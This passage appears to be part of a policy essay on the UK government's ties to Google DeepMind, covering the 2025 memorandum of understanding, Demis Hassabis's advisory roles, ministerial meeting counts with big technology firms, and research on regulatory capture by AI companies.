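Less than four months after the letter, the government and Google DeepMind agreed to work together more closely. Hassabis signed for the company, and Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, signed for DSIT. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the legal party on the company's side.

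British scientists are to get priority access to Google DeepMind's research tools. These include AI co-scientist, which helps researchers develop hypotheses, AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and the weather model WeatherNext. DeepMind and the government will also help set up automated laboratories in Britain and identify the scientific datasets that researchers most need in a form AI can use, for example in fusion energy.

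The company will work with Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, to "explore" a version of Gemini for government departments. It will also try to develop a version based on England's national curriculum, and may lend engineers to government projects. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models, joint research, and more information about how fast AI is progressing and how that affects the economy. It will also look for ways to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in the country's computer systems.

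The memorandum lasts 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding, and commits neither side to spend money. It gives Google no advantage in bidding for government contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in future purchases. It has no exclusivity clause, so ministers can make similar arrangements with Google's competitors. Any sharing of personal data would need a separate agreement, apparently because the government had learned from the Royal Free.

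Still, the benefits to Google are easy to see. Departments and schools that try Gemini may well want to buy it later, and a rule about fair bidding cannot remove the advantage of being the product officials already know. The benefits to the government are harder to measure. The memorandum does not define "priority", set targets or make anyone responsible for checking progress. It also does not promise AISI access to models before their release, which was the obvious gap after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

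The people and offices behind the memorandum have since changed. The UK government announced that on 24 July 2026 ministers moved AISI from DSIT to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and gave the AI Taskforce there the job of spreading AI through the public sector. Officials who work close to the prime minister are therefore now responsible for two of the memorandum's three parts. DSIT has been broken up, and Hassabis handed over as chief executive less than two weeks after AISI moved. The memorandum runs until about the end of 2028 but is not binding, so its value depends on whether the successors to DSIT and Hassabis want to keep to it.

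## The argument over industry influence on AI policy

Hardly anyone objected in public when ministers made Hassabis an adviser in June 2018, and searches of the coverage from that June and July turned up no named critic. techUK had "long called for industry to be deeply engaged" in the government's AI strategy, and Sue Daley, its head of data analytics and AI, said that appointing Hassabis and Goldstaub achieved this. UKAuthority repeated her comments at length. Flood quoted only ministers and Hassabis.

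DeepMind's critics at the time focused on other issues. In October 2017 medConfidential (2017) complained to the Partnership on AI, a body DeepMind had founded with other technology companies, that DeepMind had denied to the press things it had earlier told regulators. The campaigners had "few concerns" about the other DeepMind research projects they knew of. Powles and Hodson (2018) were still disputing the Royal Free deal with the company's staff. Most of the criticism of Hassabis as a government adviser came later, after he attended SAGE in 2020 and again after Labour took office in 2024.

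### Data and ownership in 2018

The House of Lords committee on AI had already asked the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which polices monopolies and mergers, to review whether big technology companies were monopolising data. In its reply that June, the UK government accepted that it might need to attach conditions to public data to prevent "data monopolies", and said it was exploring whether companies should have to disclose how they used such data. Ministers did not promise the review, but pointed to a general consultation on consumer markets and a new team of data scientists at the CMA. The reply went out partly in the name of the Office for AI, so the officials Hassabis was about to advise knew that peers were worried about companies like his employer.

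On 13 June, thirteen days before the appointment, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that governments would compete over AI, protect their own companies and block foreign takeovers. His main example was DeepMind, "arguably the most important AI lab on the planet", which Google had bought for £400 million. He asked whether ministers should have stopped the sale, and whether the state should now buy DeepMind back.

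Hogarth thought Google had been an excellent parent to DeepMind, which would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars since 2014 to do the same work independently. He wondered whether Google would want $5 billion for the company, or $50 billion. Even the lower figure was several times the value of the AI Sector Deal. When he raised the idea of a state purchase with Conservative MPs, they always brought up British Leyland, the carmaker that the state had rescued at great expense in the 1970s. He thought Labour's leaders were more interested in railways.

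Ministers took the much cheaper step of asking DeepMind's chief executive for advice. There is no sign that they had Hogarth's essay in mind. The appointment gave them a claim on some of Hassabis's time, but no say over the company. Hogarth later led the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

### The case for industry advisers

Governments ask people like Hassabis for advice because few others know the subject as well. Hogarth guessed that about 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research in 2018, and DeepMind employed an unusually large number of them. The salary the departments advertised for the head of the Office for AI was unlikely to attract many of the 700. If the departments had refused advice from anyone with a commercial interest, they would have lost much of the country's AI expertise.

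This argument is weaker for the Office's actual work on training, data sharing and public purchasing. University researchers, hospital managers and the founders of small companies knew a good deal about these subjects, and some probably knew more than Hassabis.

Unlike them, Hassabis could offer knowledge of what DeepMind was about to achieve. An adviser who runs a leading laboratory can warn officials about a new capability while they still have time to prepare for it. This seems the best reason for such a post, but it also creates the sharpest conflict of interest, because unpublished research is commercially valuable and the adviser chooses how much of it to share. No public document shows that Hassabis gave such a warning as adviser to the Office.

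Ministers also had an interest in keeping DeepMind in London. *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg commentary republished by ThePrint, explains that the location of a company's leaders matters because they make the big decisions, other senior jobs tend to end up near them, and the resulting pool of talent attracts more businesses. Good relations with the government might help keep a company's leaders where they are.

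The events of August 2026 suggest that advisory roles and agreements do little to keep control of an AI laboratory in its home country. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, works in Mountain View, California, and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He had moved to California within the past year, and oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to Constantin's (2026) *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. The laboratory is still in London, but eight years of such roles and agreements did not keep control of it there.

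The Bloomberg commentary does not blame Alphabet, which had paid for the right to run DeepMind as it pleased. It describes as remarkable how long Hassabis led the business from London. Formal promises might not have done better, since foreign buyers' pledges about British jobs are usually temporary or easy to fudge. The commentary recommends making it easier for British companies to raise money at home so that fewer need a foreign parent, a funding problem that an advisory post does not address.

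### The case against

Matt Davies's *A Lost Decade?* makes the fullest case against the British approach. Davies wrote the chapter in March 2024 for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. It covers a decade of AI policy rather than Hassabis's post, but much of it applies to his post.

Davies argues that ministers treated the growth of the AI industry as an end in itself. In both the Hall–Pesenti review and the Sector Deal, skills, data and research were means to that end. Ministers counted start-ups and private investment, and rarely asked what kind of AI industry would most benefit the public. They mostly tried to make the country's assets more useful to a growing private sector, though they could have used their control of NHS data to influence how companies behaved, passed stricter laws, blocked takeovers or bought stakes in important companies.

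He also thinks Britain depended too heavily on one company. Excluding DeepMind's papers, the British share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent, and this "national champion" was foreign-owned. Weak institutions at the centre of government made the dependence worse, since ministers without enough expertise of their own had to rely on industry's.

Davies rejects Hogarth's question about buying DeepMind back. He doubts that the company was ever truly independent, because American venture capital had paid for its early work and its founders shared Silicon Valley's idea of how to develop AI. Hogarth himself had acknowledged the foreign money. Davies is probably right that a change of owner would not have produced a different kind of AI, but he gives too little attention to the narrower question of control, since a British owner could at least have decided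 where the company's leaders worked.

His account of how ministers framed the policy is convincing, since anyone can check it against the documents. But the review and the Sector Deal came out before Hassabis's appointment, so his advice to the Office for AI cannot have caused the emphasis on growth. More likely, ministers appointed him because they already saw AI policy as a way to help the industry grow.

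Other critics have objected to the access itself. In *Is Demis Hassabis' presence on SAGE a conflict of interest?*, Tom Clarke (2020) wrote for ITV News that Google might now have "a direct line" to confidential information about the epidemic. Of the 50 scientists on the published list of SAGE participants, Hassabis was the only one not employed by a university, a public body or a charity. The list said he had attended in a "personal capacity as a data scientist", while a government spokesperson told Clarke he was there as a fellow of the Royal Society. Clarke had no evidence that Hassabis passed anything to Google, but he questioned what would have prevented it, and neither the government nor DeepMind told him.

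### Four links between access and benefit

People who accuse a company of undue influence usually claim that it had access to officials, that it gave them advice, that they changed a decision as a result, and that the company benefited. Each claim needs its own evidence, but evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the rest.

Hassabis's title very probably gave him access to officials, though no published document records him attending a meeting as adviser to the Office for AI. Any advice he gave in the role is not public either, so nobody can trace a decision to it. The Office's best-known early projects also have other origins. The Hall–Pesenti review had recommended data trusts, for example, and the Sector Deal had set out the Office's work on skills.

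DeepMind stood to gain from the Office's work because it needed AI graduates and wanted access to public data. But so did its competitors, and all of them would have benefited even if Hassabis had never been involved. The clearest benefit to DeepMind was the appointment itself, which was valuable to the company whether or not he gave any advice. Less than a year after the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in its dealings with DeepMind, ministers were presenting its chief executive as a "world-leading expert" whom they trusted.

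The four links leave out one kind of influence. Officials who think of DeepMind as a national asset may never propose a rule that would annoy it, so there is no decision for the company to change. Much of Davies's criticism concerns this kind of influence. It could well be true, but it is hard to test, because a minister who has absorbed a company's view looks much like one who reached the same view alone. The Conservative MPs who told Hogarth about British Leyland, for example, had reasons unrelated to Google for not wanting to intervene in business.

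### Access since 2020

Later contacts are better documented. In 2020 NHSX, then the unit in charge of the health service's digital technology, asked Mustafa Suleyman to help it explore how to collect patient data during the pandemic. He had left DeepMind for another job at Google the previous December. One question was whether Google's cloud products would suit the NHS's planned data store, according to Digital Health News' *NHSX denies conflict of interest over DeepMind founder’s advisory role* (2020). NHSX gave him an email address, which he did not use.

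A spokesperson for NHSX said that Suleyman had volunteered his time for free and that there "is and never has been any conflict of interest". This is hard to accept, because a Google employee was helping a public body consider whether to use a Google product, which is a conflict whether or not he was paid. The denial would have been more persuasive if NHSX had explained how it kept him away from the choice of supplier.

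Google said Hassabis's role never went beyond an initial exploration, and there is no sign that the company gained much from it. Narayanan (2025), in *Starmer's race to AI-fy public services*, notes that the American data company Palantir supplied the NHS with data infrastructure during the pandemic for £1 and later won a contract worth more than £300 million. Hassabis had a clear conflict of interest, but the large contract went to a company other than Google.

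The most direct evidence about Hassabis concerns a meeting on 24 July 2024, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, met him and about half a dozen civil servants for 25 minutes to discuss plans to use AI across the public sector, especially in health. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, a 2025 investigation, draws on papers the outlet obtained through a freedom of information request. The papers show that Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety.

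This goes well beyond the duties that ministers announced in 2018. The papers establish that Hassabis had access to the minister and had agreed to give advice, including on laws that might bind his own company. They do not show what he later said or whether Kyle acted on it. The words "from industry" count in the government's favour, since officials evidently knew whose view they were getting. The arrangement's weakness was that it appeared one-sided. Narayanan, who writes for the campaign group The Citizens, notes that Kyle is not known to have asked anyone in civil society for similar advice.

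### What meeting counts can show

Democracy for Sale also found that ministers met Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times between July and December 2024, and that senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office met them another 47 times. Two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had 24 meetings with ministers. The total was 161 meetings, or about six a week. Google had 46, more than any other company and about a third of the five companies' total.

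Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University, called the scale of access "shocking". She said many people in civil society found it harder to talk to this government about technology than to the last one, and that ministers seemed to listen only to those "with something to sell".

A DSIT spokesperson replied that the department made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and would always act in the public interest. The spokesperson added that the government had secured £44 billion of AI investment in the past year. In the Lords, the minister Baroness Jones said the claim that the government listened only to big technology companies was "as unfair as it is unfounded". DSIT has a reasonable point, since a technology department needs to meet technology companies to do its job well. But the investment figure does not address Neff's question about the people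 ministers did not meet.

The counts are good evidence that Google had frequent access, and more than its rivals, but much weaker evidence of influence. Google sells cloud computing and advertising, runs a search engine and employs thousands of people in Britain, so many of the meetings may have had little to do with AI policy. A short introduction counts the same as a long negotiation, and a phone call or text message may not count at all. The totals also include no comparable figure for universities, unions or charities, so they cannot show that ministers shut anyone out.

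The official descriptions of the meetings seldom give much detail. According to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services*, senior DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024. They recorded the purpose of one meeting as a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government". One official flew out to see the company for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue", a trip that cost taxpayers more than £6,000. Freedom of information requests can fill some of the gaps, but officials heavily redacted many of the papers they gave Democracy for Sale, and Narayanan reports that the government has repeatedly refused to release details of important ministerial meetings.

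Papers about Amazon contain stronger evidence of industry influence than anything produced about Hassabis. In September 2024 Kyle told Amazon's cloud business that he "would advocate" for it with the CMA, which then had two investigations open into Amazon. The CMA dropped one of them later that month and continued the other. The timing does not prove that Kyle affected the result, and he acknowledged that the regulator was independent.

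### Does the post count as regulatory capture?

Researchers call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules or oversight meant to govern it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research. Seven experts developed the list in weekly meetings over ten months. Birhane and colleagues then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection they had compiled and 75 taken from Reuters coverage of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

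The researchers found 249 instances in the 100 articles, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing laws. Companies and officials most often justified these practices by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, a claim that appeared in 16 articles.

The totals should be read with some caution. Two people labelled each article separately before agreeing on final labels, and at first they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the team's own collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what it causes. A comment on the findings in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how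 ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* goes a little further, suggesting that attempts at capture "hint at" a loss of power for citizens.

The British critics are also not fully independent of one another. Birhane and colleagues cite Democracy for Sale's investigation and thank a Matt Davies, presumably the AI Now author, for his comments.

Hassabis's 2018 post fits one of the five broad categories used by Birhane and colleagues, "conflicting involvement", which covers conflicts arising from a person's position. It fits their specific mechanisms less well. "Direct involvement in rulemaking" requires a person to help develop law or policy without authorisation, but ministers appointed Hassabis openly and gave him no known part in making rules. The "sense check" of 2024 comes closer because it covered legislation, but Kyle had agreed to it. Birhane and colleagues note that the government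 has delayed its AI bill, though no published document connects the delay with Hassabis.

If Davies is right about the emphasis on growth, "government adopting industry framing" describes British policy as a whole better than it describes the role of Hassabis, who became an adviser after ministers had settled on that emphasis. The Office for AI was not a regulator, so even if it had done everything DeepMind wanted, it would not have been a captured regulator in the usual sense.

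The term "revolving door", for people moving between government and the companies it oversees, describes Séb Krier better than Hassabis, who never left DeepMind. Krier was head of regulation at the Office for AI, where he led a review of AI in the public sector, and he now leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*. The biography gives no dates for either job, so it is unclear whether he went straight from one to the other.

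A former official takes useful knowledge to a company, including how civil servants think and whom to call. Officials who hope for such a job may also be lenient towards a future employer, though nothing suggests that Krier was. Davies cites a 2022 article by Krier, the economist Mariana Mazzucato and others in support of the view that governments should steer AI investment towards public goals, which is close to what Davies himself wants.
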